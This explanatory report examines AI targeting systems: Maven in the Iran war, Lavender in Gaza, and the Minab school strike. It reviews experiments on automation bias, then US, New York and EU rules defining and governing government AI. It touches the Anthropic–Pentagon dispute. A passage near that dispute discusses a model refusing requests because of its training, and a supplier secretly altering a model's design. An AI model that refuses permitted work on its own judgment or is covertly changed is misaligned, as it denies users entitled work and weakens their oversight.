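In Iran, Maven collected radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and combined them into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the US unit best placed to strike each target and proposed courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave this description at a Palantir conference in March, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff plan strikes in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

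The division of work varies between commands, but it looks roughly like this:

| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Combines sensor data and intelligence reports on one map | Decide where to send drones and satellites |
| Identifying | Marks objects in images and links them to existing records | Check the marks and keep the records up to date |
| Nominating | Recommends targets and ranks them | Build a file on each target, and add or remove targets |
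| Matching | Suggests a unit, a munition and a route | Accept or change the plan |
| Approving | Displays the file | Weigh the military value against the expected harm to civilians, take legal advice and decide |
| Striking | Guides the missile | Launch it |
| Assessing | Helps compare images from before and after | Work out what the weapon hit and whom it killed |

People take part in every step, but the person who approves the strike mostly sees the results of earlier steps. If a record lists a building as a barracks, the software marks it as a barracks on the map, recommends it as a target and suggests a missile suited to barracks. Each later step makes the strike look better prepared without adding any evidence that the building is a barracks.

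The software also makes mistakes. According to Pentagon data published in 2024, which Air Force Times cited after the war began, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures are old and probably understate the current version's accuracy.

CSIS notes that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg designated Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, which made it a permanent part of the military's budget. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose language model, helped to organise the first 1,000 attacks.

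### Lavender

Most public information about Lavender comes from one article. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *"Lavender": The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a militant. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed wing. Officers chose the score above which a person became a possible target, so lowering it made the list longer. At its peak, the list had about 37,000 names. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a listed man entered his home, and the air force often bombed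 him there.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and allowed staff to use its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could not catch a man whom Lavender had listed by mistake.

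If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people did not belong on the list. One person would need 206 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work, to check each name for 20 seconds, and about 18 years to spend an hour on each. The list is not a count of people attacked, so these figures describe the checking required, not the number of wrongful deaths.

The Israeli army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. Such a database could still produce scores, so the two accounts are partly compatible. They conflict over whether analysts actually examined targets independently, and no official inquiry appears to have published a finding on this.

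### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian harm, counted at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded. The Iranian authorities put the deaths at 168, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Most counts include about 120 children. The Iranian judiciary's news agency listed both boys and girls among the dead, though many reports describe the school as a girls' school.

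The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military, and had once been inside the same compound. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show separate entrances being built for the school between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area from 2017. US databases still listed the site as military in 2026.

The most detailed account of what went wrong comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account. The officials blamed bad intelligence, old satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and the software returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected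 Maven to flag old or contradictory records, although it is unclear why.

At least one analyst noticed the change and, in 2019, recorded remarks about the site in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the people who planned the strike never saw them. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

A different account appeared in July. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the account of users waiting for a flag that never came, unless the warnings appeared in another program or reached different people. Which account is right affects whether the failure was a human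 decision to ignore warnings or something much closer to automation bias, with users trusting software that gave none.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Two people who know the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and Torpey reports that these have already caught some anomalies. The company could therefore build such a check, but this does not show that its contract required one in February.

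The only published official finding comes from the United Nations. In September, its fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the mission asked US officials for information and got no response. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective, a conclusion that doesn't depend on whether software recommended the target.

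The Pentagon has published no findings. Its inquiry has gone as follows:

- In March, the military opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, a US official said, according to Michigan Public (2026).
- In April, investigators sent their findings to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. An official told CNN, in a story that KEYT carried, that the later delay came from a need to examine failures going back years.
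- In May, Central Command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike.
- By early July, military leaders had still not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, a standard intelligence review, according to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.
- In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would stay closed until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest, as Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed.
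- On 26 November the findings were still unreleased, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

### One target every 86 seconds

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. This interval would equal the time a person had to review each target, as critics sometimes assume, only if one person reviewed them all in sequence and no reviews began before the war.

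The average review time is the total time that all reviewers spent, before and during the strikes, divided by the number of targets. Suppose 50 people each work a 12-hour shift on the first day. Together they have 600 hours, or 36 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If planners had already spent 2,000 hours on the same list, the average would rise to 2.6 hours, even though the pace of the strikes is the same.

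Much of the planning happened beforehand. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites The Washington Post, US officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years, and staff added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. The later pace also suggests a prepared list. O'Connor counts 13,000 targets after a month, or about 430 a day, less than half the rate of the first day. The school was hit on the first morning, so any review of it probably took place before the 24 hours began, and almost nothing about how long anyone looked at its file can be inferred from the 86-second figure.

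The figure is more useful for estimating how many people a second check would need. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which is a little over a week's work for ten people and more than 12 weeks' work for one. Central Command's group for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Torpey, and no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon dismantled the wider civilian-protection programme after Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. Bloomberg's sources said that the pace left less time for extra confirmations, which is better evidence of hurried review than the division is.

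More time would not have helped a reviewer who looked at the same old file. Semafor's sources point out that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new satellite images with older ones. A quick check against an independent source might have worked better. This school was on a public map, and checking 1,000 targets against the map at one minute each would take about 17 hours.

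### How well people check machine advice

Several experiments have measured how often people catch a machine's mistakes. *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, published by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in 2024, came closest to the situation of a person approving a strike. Its 558 participants briefly saw aerial images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. An AI gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs. The AI's answers were random, but when they differed from the participants' answers, participants reversed themselves about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

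*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also published in 2024, reports a much larger experiment by Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the weapons directive, and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants answered, received advice from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. Some descriptions of the adviser suggested more confidence than others.

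People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Harder tasks and confident-sounding advisers also affected how often people switched. A short introductory course could therefore move some staff from distrusting a system to relying on it too much. But the participants were members of the public, and an officer who identifies aircraft for a living may behave differently.

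Professional skill and training do not remove the problem. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues published *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases. One group could consult correct advice from a language model, while the other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. No group worked without advice, so the trial shows the effect of wrong advice compared with correct advice but cannot show whether doctors would do better alone.

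The work needed to reject a suggestion also affects how carefully people review it. Jacob Beck and colleagues tested this in their 2025 paper *Bias in the Loop*, with 2,784 people who reviewed an AI's labels on images. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Targeting software could create the same incentive if approving a target took one click and rejecting it required a written explanation.

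Some designs improve checking. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested several with 199 participants, who had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation did, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an army that chose software by user preference might choose a less effective design.

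Seeing software fail during training can help too. In a 2008 experiment, J. Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the program make mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, but they still did not check everything. The sample is small, but trainers can easily copy the method by planting a few wrong targets in an exercise and showing staff which ones they approved.

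In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that most assume people can provide oversight that they generally cannot. Green argues that these policies also cause harm, because a human reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then get a chance to review the decision.

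The experiments on design are a reason to keep human review, but they also support Green's demand for evidence. A reviewer who catches most errors under one interface may catch few under another, so a rule that only requires a reviewer does little to determine how many errors are caught. All of these studies also gave participants some chance to notice that the advice was wrong. At Minab, staff with an old file may have had no such chance, and training them to be sceptical would not have added the missing playground to the picture.

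### Whose judgment selected the school

A Defense Department official told NOTUS that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. Much of the evidence from Minab fits this view. People maintained the database that listed the school as a base, kept the analyst's remarks in a separate system, cut the staff who might have checked the site, and chose the pace. Semafor's sources blame people, not AI, and point to outdated information. If CNN's sources are right, people also overrode explicit warnings.

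Similar errors happened long before Maven. In 1999 US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases meant to catch such mistakes did not have the embassy's new address. A military with bad records can hit the wrong building without any AI, and on present evidence the strike on Minab might have happened without it too.

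The opposing view is that effective authority has moved to the software, although formal authority has not. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence, which makes it hard to keep meaningful human control over targets. The software also does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations that a flaw in its design can have outsized effects. A commander who receives 1,000 recommendations is in much the same position as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, for whom it is often sensible to accept a proposal without examining it.

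This view is convincing for Lavender if the officers' account is accurate. The software chose the names, and a 20-second check of a person's sex could not catch most of its mistakes. The view is less convincing for Maven, because the central error at Minab was in the records, not in the software's inferences. Overreliance still helps explain why nobody caught the error. Staff who believe a program checks for outdated data have less reason to check for it themselves, even if the program never did.

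The proposed repairs carry the same risk. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that software will compare target lists with services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review. That would probably have flagged the school. But it would also make the users' mistaken belief partly true, and they might then check even less for errors that a map wouldn't reveal, such as overlooking a family sheltering in an otherwise empty warehouse.

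Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, thinks the choice between human and machine matters less than whether anyone checks the results afterwards. Lewis told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it copies existing methods. Hudson similarly complains that no rule required the Pentagon to pause or order an independent audit after a strike as deadly as the one on Minab. In a campaign of 13,000 targets, checks after one strike could protect people near later targets, though they come too late for that strike's victims.

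### Which definition would have required a review

A person approved the targets, so the Pentagon's definition, which is based on the authority to act, did not bring Maven under senior review before the war. CSIS's wider definition would have left it out for the same reason. Noah Tan writes in Just Security that AI used in Iran automated or advised on steps before and after the firing of weapons, where a definition centred on the weapon is least useful.

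A definition based on effective authority would be more relevant, but it is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows how often commanders will reject a system's recommendations until they use it. Even then, a rejection rate near zero could mean that the recommendations are excellent or that commanders aren't checking them. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued after Minab that militaries should not make targeting decisions "based solely on automated or AI-generated recommendations". The word "solely" allows almost any system, since an army can point to the person who approved the strike.

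According to NOTUS, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it would apply to planning software whether or not that software counts as a weapon. But it would not require anyone to measure how much judgment the reviewers exercise.

A definition based on the human work replaced would have covered both Maven and Lavender early, because analysts would otherwise sort the intelligence and nominate the targets. To prevent the strike on Minab, the review would have had to test the software together with its data and its users. The Pentagon had already measured how well Maven recognised objects, and a better score on that test would not have corrected a record that was years out of date.

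Such a test is not difficult to design. Suppose testers take 1,000 old target files and plant among them 50 sites that have since become schools, clinics or homes. One team prepares a strike list with the software, and another works from the same records without it, at its normal speed. If 45 of the 50 sites reach the first team's approved list and 44 reach the second's, the records are the main problem, and replacing the software would achieve little. If 45 still reach the first team's list but only 20 reach the second's, the software has cut the share of errors that people catch from 60% to 10%, even though a person approved every target on both lists.

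## American legal definitions of AI and the rules for government purchases

The United States has no single legal definition of AI. Congress has written several for particular statutes, and the White House draws on them when it sets rules for the software that federal agencies buy and use. Section 238(g) of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019 and a later definition in title 15 of the US Code, section 9401(3), are especially important for purchasing. Both define "artificial intelligence" rather than "autonomy", and they create duties for buyers only through the rules in which they are used.

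### Two federal definitions

Section 238(g) began as a stopgap definition of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), it applied only to section 238, which also required the defence secretary to produce a definition by August 2019. Section 238(g) gives five descriptions of AI, and a system needs to fit only one. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces most of the text. The other definition, in the U.S. Code (2024), describes one kind of system, which perceives an environment, turns what it perceives into a model, and uses the model to formulate options.

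| Phrase | Definition | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| "without significant human oversight" | 238(g) | Independence from people, which is close to authority |
| "can learn from experience" | 238(g) | A technical ability |
| "human-like perception", cognition, planning and so on | 238(g) | Human work |
| "think or act like a human" | 238(g) | Resemblance to people |
| "approximate a cognitive task" | 238(g) | Human work |
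| "decision making, and acting" | 238(g) | The capability to act, with no mention of permission |
| "human-defined objectives" | 9401(3) | Authority, since people set the goals |
| "predictions, recommendations or decisions" | 9401(3) | Human work or authority, but a prediction is enough |
| "perceive real and virtual environments" | 9401(3) | Human work |
| "formulate options for information or action" | 9401(3) | Human work, with the choice possibly left to a person |

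The phrase about human oversight does little to narrow section 238(g). It is followed by "or", so a system that learns from data counts even under constant supervision. The phrases about human work are also looser than the FAA's definition of automation, because people need not have done the work before. For example, software that reads the number plate of every car on a motorway would meet section 238(g).

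Section 9401(3) includes systems that only give advice. A computer that offers a set of alternatives, which is level 2 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, can meet the definition. The phrase "human-defined objectives" is odd because, read literally, it would exclude software that chose its own goals. Someone nearly always gives the software an initial goal, so the phrase probably excludes few systems.

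Both definitions would cover the Maven targeting software. They are much broader than the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and a rule that imposed expensive requirements on everything they cover would also burden a translation tool or a program that sorts emails. Purchasing rules therefore usually need a second, narrower test for when such requirements apply.

### A fraud-ranking program under the budget office's rules

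Suppose a federal benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a month and has enough investigators to check 2,000. It buys software trained on old fraud cases to rank new claims by how suspicious they look. The agency must follow two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers the use of AI, and M-25-22 covers its purchase. The trade publication MeriTalk noted that M-25-21 closely follows the Biden administration's guidance. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, still treated M-25-21 as current.

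The ranking software is AI under M-25-21, which adopts the definition in section 238(g) and adds notes on how to interpret it. Under one note, simple models are not exempt, so a formula with six variables counts if the software learned it from data. Under another, the definition includes systems with and without human oversight, from fully autonomous to not autonomous at all.

The notes exclude software whose behaviour comes only from rules that people wrote. If staff wrote a program that gave each claim ten points for a recent change of bank account and five for a missing document, it would not be AI under the memo, even if it ranked the same people at the top as a learned model. The fixed rule that suspends a payment when a form is late is also excluded. An agency could replace a learned model with written rules that imitate it, and claimants would then face much the same errors with fewer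 protections under the memo.

The second trigger is a "high-impact" use, in which the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, health or access to government services. A use can be high-impact even if a person is involved in the decision, so the test is close to one of effective authority. It is also broader than a test of whether a decision rests "solely" on a machine's output, since a decision can have more than one principal basis.

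To apply the test to the ranking software, suppose that 1% of the claims, or 1,000, are fraudulent, and that the top 2,000 contain 400 of them. Checking 2,000 claims at random would find about 20, so the software is very useful. But investigators also check 1,600 honest people. They may clear all of them, but if the agency stops payments during a check, each of those people has already lost income. The ranking also determines which 98,000 claims nobody examines, including 600 fraudulent ones, and investigators have no influence over these even if they have full authority over the claims they check.

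M-25-21 presumes that AI used to detect fraud against government services is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for the agency's actions. An official can determine otherwise, but must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must generally publish a summary of the determination and the reasons for it. The chief AI officer can reverse the determination.

An agency might argue that the ranking is only one of several things investigators consider. It could check this by comparing the claims investigators opened with the software's top 2,000. If 1,950 claims were on both lists, the ranking was a principal basis in practice, even if it is described differently in the office manual. M-25-21 does not require this comparison, which would take little effort and make the exemption harder to abuse.

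Once a use is high-impact, the agency must:

- test the software before using it, under conditions that reflect expected real-world results
- complete an impact assessment covering the purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, with comments from an independent reviewer in the agency and the signature of whoever accepts the risk
- monitor the software for changes and harmful effects
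- train and assess the staff who use it
- provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. They must safely stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply. The duties are sensible for the ranking software, particularly the appeal requirement, but phrases such as "when appropriate" leave agencies a lot of discretion. An agency without access to the model may give test data to the vendor and rely on the results the vendor returns. The memo also sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch, so it only partly meets Ben Green's demand for evidence that oversight works.

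A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still follow them where practicable and let the people affected opt out when possible. The officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary.

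M-25-21 exempts intelligence agencies from its duties for high-impact AI, and none of the memo applies to AI that is a component of a national security system. Software such as Maven meets the definition of AI that the memo borrows, but the memo's protections do not apply to it. The exclusion depends on where the government uses the software, not on how much human work the software does or what it may do alone.

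M-25-22 applies earlier, when the agency writes the contract. Covington (2025), a law firm, describes the policies as aimed at software that agencies use primarily for its AI, not software that merely contains some. Contracts must bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. The agency buying the ranking software also needs terms that let it comply with M-25-21. If the vendor can change the model without notice, the agency's earlier tests may no longer describe the software that is ranking claims. Rights to be notified of changes and to run its own tests would be more useful to the agency than a general promise of accuracy.

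### Anthropic's limits on military use

Contracts can also restrict what a buyer does with AI. The US military began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, according to a later court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded "any lawful use", which conflicted with both prohibitions. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and the company refused on the 26th.

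The contract's prohibition on autonomous warfare defined autonomy by the authority to act. It was stricter than Directive 3000.09 because it ruled out even weapons that could pass the Pentagon's senior review. The two sides disagreed about where the limit should be and who should set it.

At the end of February, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that accepted use for all lawful purposes. Under the contract language it published, its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction is much weaker than Anthropic's similar-sounding prohibition, because the directive does not require an operator in the loop.

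The government's response to Anthropic went well beyond ending a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

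Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached different results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights by punishing it for criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin considered the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with Anthropic after the designation inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. He added that a company remains free to criticise the government and decline its business.

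On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a 2018 law on government supply chain security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

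Katsas's argument concerns effective authority. A contract can give the Pentagon the formal right to use a model for any lawful purpose, but the company that trains the model influences which requests it will carry out. Park's experiments, in which alignment training made a model's recommendations more rigid, suggest that this influence is real. But every supplier that trains or updates a model has this influence, including those that accepted the Pentagon's wording. The argument therefore supports testing models and controlling updates more than it supports excluding one company, unless there is evidence that this company would use its influence covertly. Lin's finding about the Pentagon's behaviour makes that evidence look weak, but the appeals court considered the department's support ample.

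On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided on the request by early December.

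### New terms for other suppliers

NSPM-11 extends the argument over control to every supplier of national security AI. It uses the definition of AI in section 9401(3), so it covers software that only makes recommendations, including Maven. National security agencies must test AI systems and ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent their use, disable or degrade them, or materially modify them without the government's knowledge and approval.

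These terms restrict what the supplier is able to do, as well as what it is allowed to do. A promise not to switch off a model would not be enough if the company could still do so from its own data centre. It is reasonable to worry about this for a targeting program in the middle of an operation. The terms are less clear about a model that refuses a request because of its training. The refusal prevents a use, but the government may have known about it when it bought the model. A contractual prohibition differs from both cases because it gives the supplier a legal right but no technical control.

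Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as an order to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The White House text is somewhat narrower. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. A single request for a limit during negotiations would not obviously qualify. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year, such as for urgent operations or testing, and must report each exception within 30 days to two of the president's senior advisers.

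The memorandum gave officials until 3 September to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems that followed M-25-21 as far as they considered appropriate. Such a policy could require testing and impact assessments for software like Maven without classifying it as a weapon. The memorandum also requires respect for civil liberties and bars unlawful surveillance, but *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses its language on rights as lip service. If suppliers can no longer restrict surveillance by contract, those protections depend more on the agencies conducting the surveillance.

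The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many civilian agencies buy through, proposed similar terms in March 2026. Its draft clause would give the government a licence to use AI for any lawful government purpose and prohibit systems from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The administration put the draft out for comment, and it binds nobody until it becomes part of a contract. Under such a clause, the vendor of the fraud-ranking software could not insist that the agency using it keep paying claimants during a check. That agency would have to impose the limit on itself, perhaps after its impact assessment.

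### New York's protection for public employees

New York State's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act (LOADinG Act) began as a law about how agencies make decisions and became mainly a law about public employees' jobs. Its protections for workers concern the literal replacement of human work, in which an AI system takes over duties that current employees perform.

The original text of the New York State Senate's *LOADinG Act* (2023) covered software that would "automate, support, or replace human decision-making", including software that applied fixed rules. State agencies could not use or buy such software for benefits, or for anything else with a material impact on people's rights or welfare, without "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's limits, be trained to use it, and have authority to change its decisions. Agencies also had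 to assess each system's accuracy and bias at least every two years and stop using it if it produced discriminatory results.

Those rules would have covered both the fraud-ranking software and the fixed payment rule, but they never took effect. The legislature passed and repealed them twice, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, an analysis by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes the employment protections.

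| Date signed | Review and impact assessments | Protection for employees |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Required | State agencies, for existing and future duties |
| February 2025 | Repealed | State agencies, for existing duties only |
| December 2025 | Restored in part, for all government agencies | Extended to school districts and public universities |
| February 2026 | Repealed again | Extended to counties, cities, towns, villages and community colleges |

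Under the current law, the use of an AI system must not lead to a public employee's dismissal or displacement, or to a cut in regular hours, wages or benefits. An employer also may not transfer "existing duties and functions" from employees to the system. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) sets these protections to expire on 1 July 2028.

The unions that supported the law have been open about its purpose. NYSUT (2025), a teachers' union, wrote of protecting public employees' important role in running the state. The City University of New York staff union said its amendments would protect jobs there. These are legitimate aims for a labour law. A clerk whose duties disappear may find no other job in the same town, and a union that can bargain over automation can win retraining or a slower transition. Even without the Act, a union filed a charge against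 Nassau County's district attorney in 2025 over automated data entry that it said reduced members' overtime.

The Manhattan Institute objects that the ban on transferring duties applies even if nobody loses a job or any money. For example, an agency could not give clerks' work to software even after they retired. The institute's strongest evidence concerns possible savings. A study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers found that an AI assistant raised productivity by 14% on average, and British civil servants who tried an AI assistant reported saving 26 minutes a day. These findings show what public offices could gain from AI, but the tools helped employees with their work and may not transfer any duty to an AI system, so the law might not prevent those gains.

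The Manhattan Institute's further claim that the law prevents AI from doing almost any task civil servants now perform is probably too strong. The protections use a definition from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), which closely follows section 9401(3) but adds that the system's use must be able to "directly impact the public", meaning that it would control, materially affect or meaningfully influence activities that bear on people's safety, welfare or rights. A program that assigns parking spaces to staff would presumably fall outside this definition, and the Institute acknowledges that a drafting assistant might too, on a narrow reading. It found no court or agency decision that interprets the main terms and no formal disputes under the Act, although such cases often stay private for a year or more.

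The definition also excludes "basic automation" and systems in which fixed triggers start predetermined actions, which is a strange gap in a law about displacement. The Act would apply if a county replaced three clerks with a model that learned to sort forms, but not if it replaced them with a fixed rule that rejects late forms. In the second case, the clerks would have to rely on their contract or other employment law.

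Whether the agency can use the fraud-ranking software depends on whether its employees already do that work. If three employees now sort claims by hand, the agency may not transfer that duty to the software, even if the software makes half as many mistakes and all three keep their pay. If the agency is starting a new benefit, there is no existing duty to transfer, and the ban on automating future duties is gone, so it can use the software from the first day, even if the software is badly inaccurate.

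The Act's other transparency rules don't fill that gap. The state must publish an inventory of its agencies' AI systems, and public employers must list the tools they use to make employment decisions, though local employers must do so only as far as feasible. In April 2025 the state comptroller found that New York had no functioning inventory and no process for monitoring whether agencies followed its policy on human oversight. Someone whose benefits stop because the software ranked an honest claim near the top has no right to a human review under the LOADinG Act, and has a much weaker case than the employee who used to sort the claims.

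## The EU AI Act

New York's law protects the employee who used to sort benefit claims, while the European Union's main law on AI gives more attention to the claimant. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, applies to both private companies and public bodies. It defines "AI system" but not "autonomy", and it attaches no duties to most systems that meet the definition. The expensive duties depend mainly on what people use a system for.

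### Autonomy and inference in the definition

Under Article 3(1), an AI system runs on machines, has a design that allows for "varying levels of autonomy", and infers from its input how to produce an output that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The output may be a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or content such as text. The system may keep learning after its release, but it doesn't have to. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention.

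In practice, a system needs very little independence to meet the "some degree" requirement. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude only systems that work entirely under manual control. A program that produces a recommendation from data someone typed in is independent enough, because nobody specified the exact output. Read literally, the autonomy test would also cover a spreadsheet that adds up a column, since the user enters the figures but not the total.

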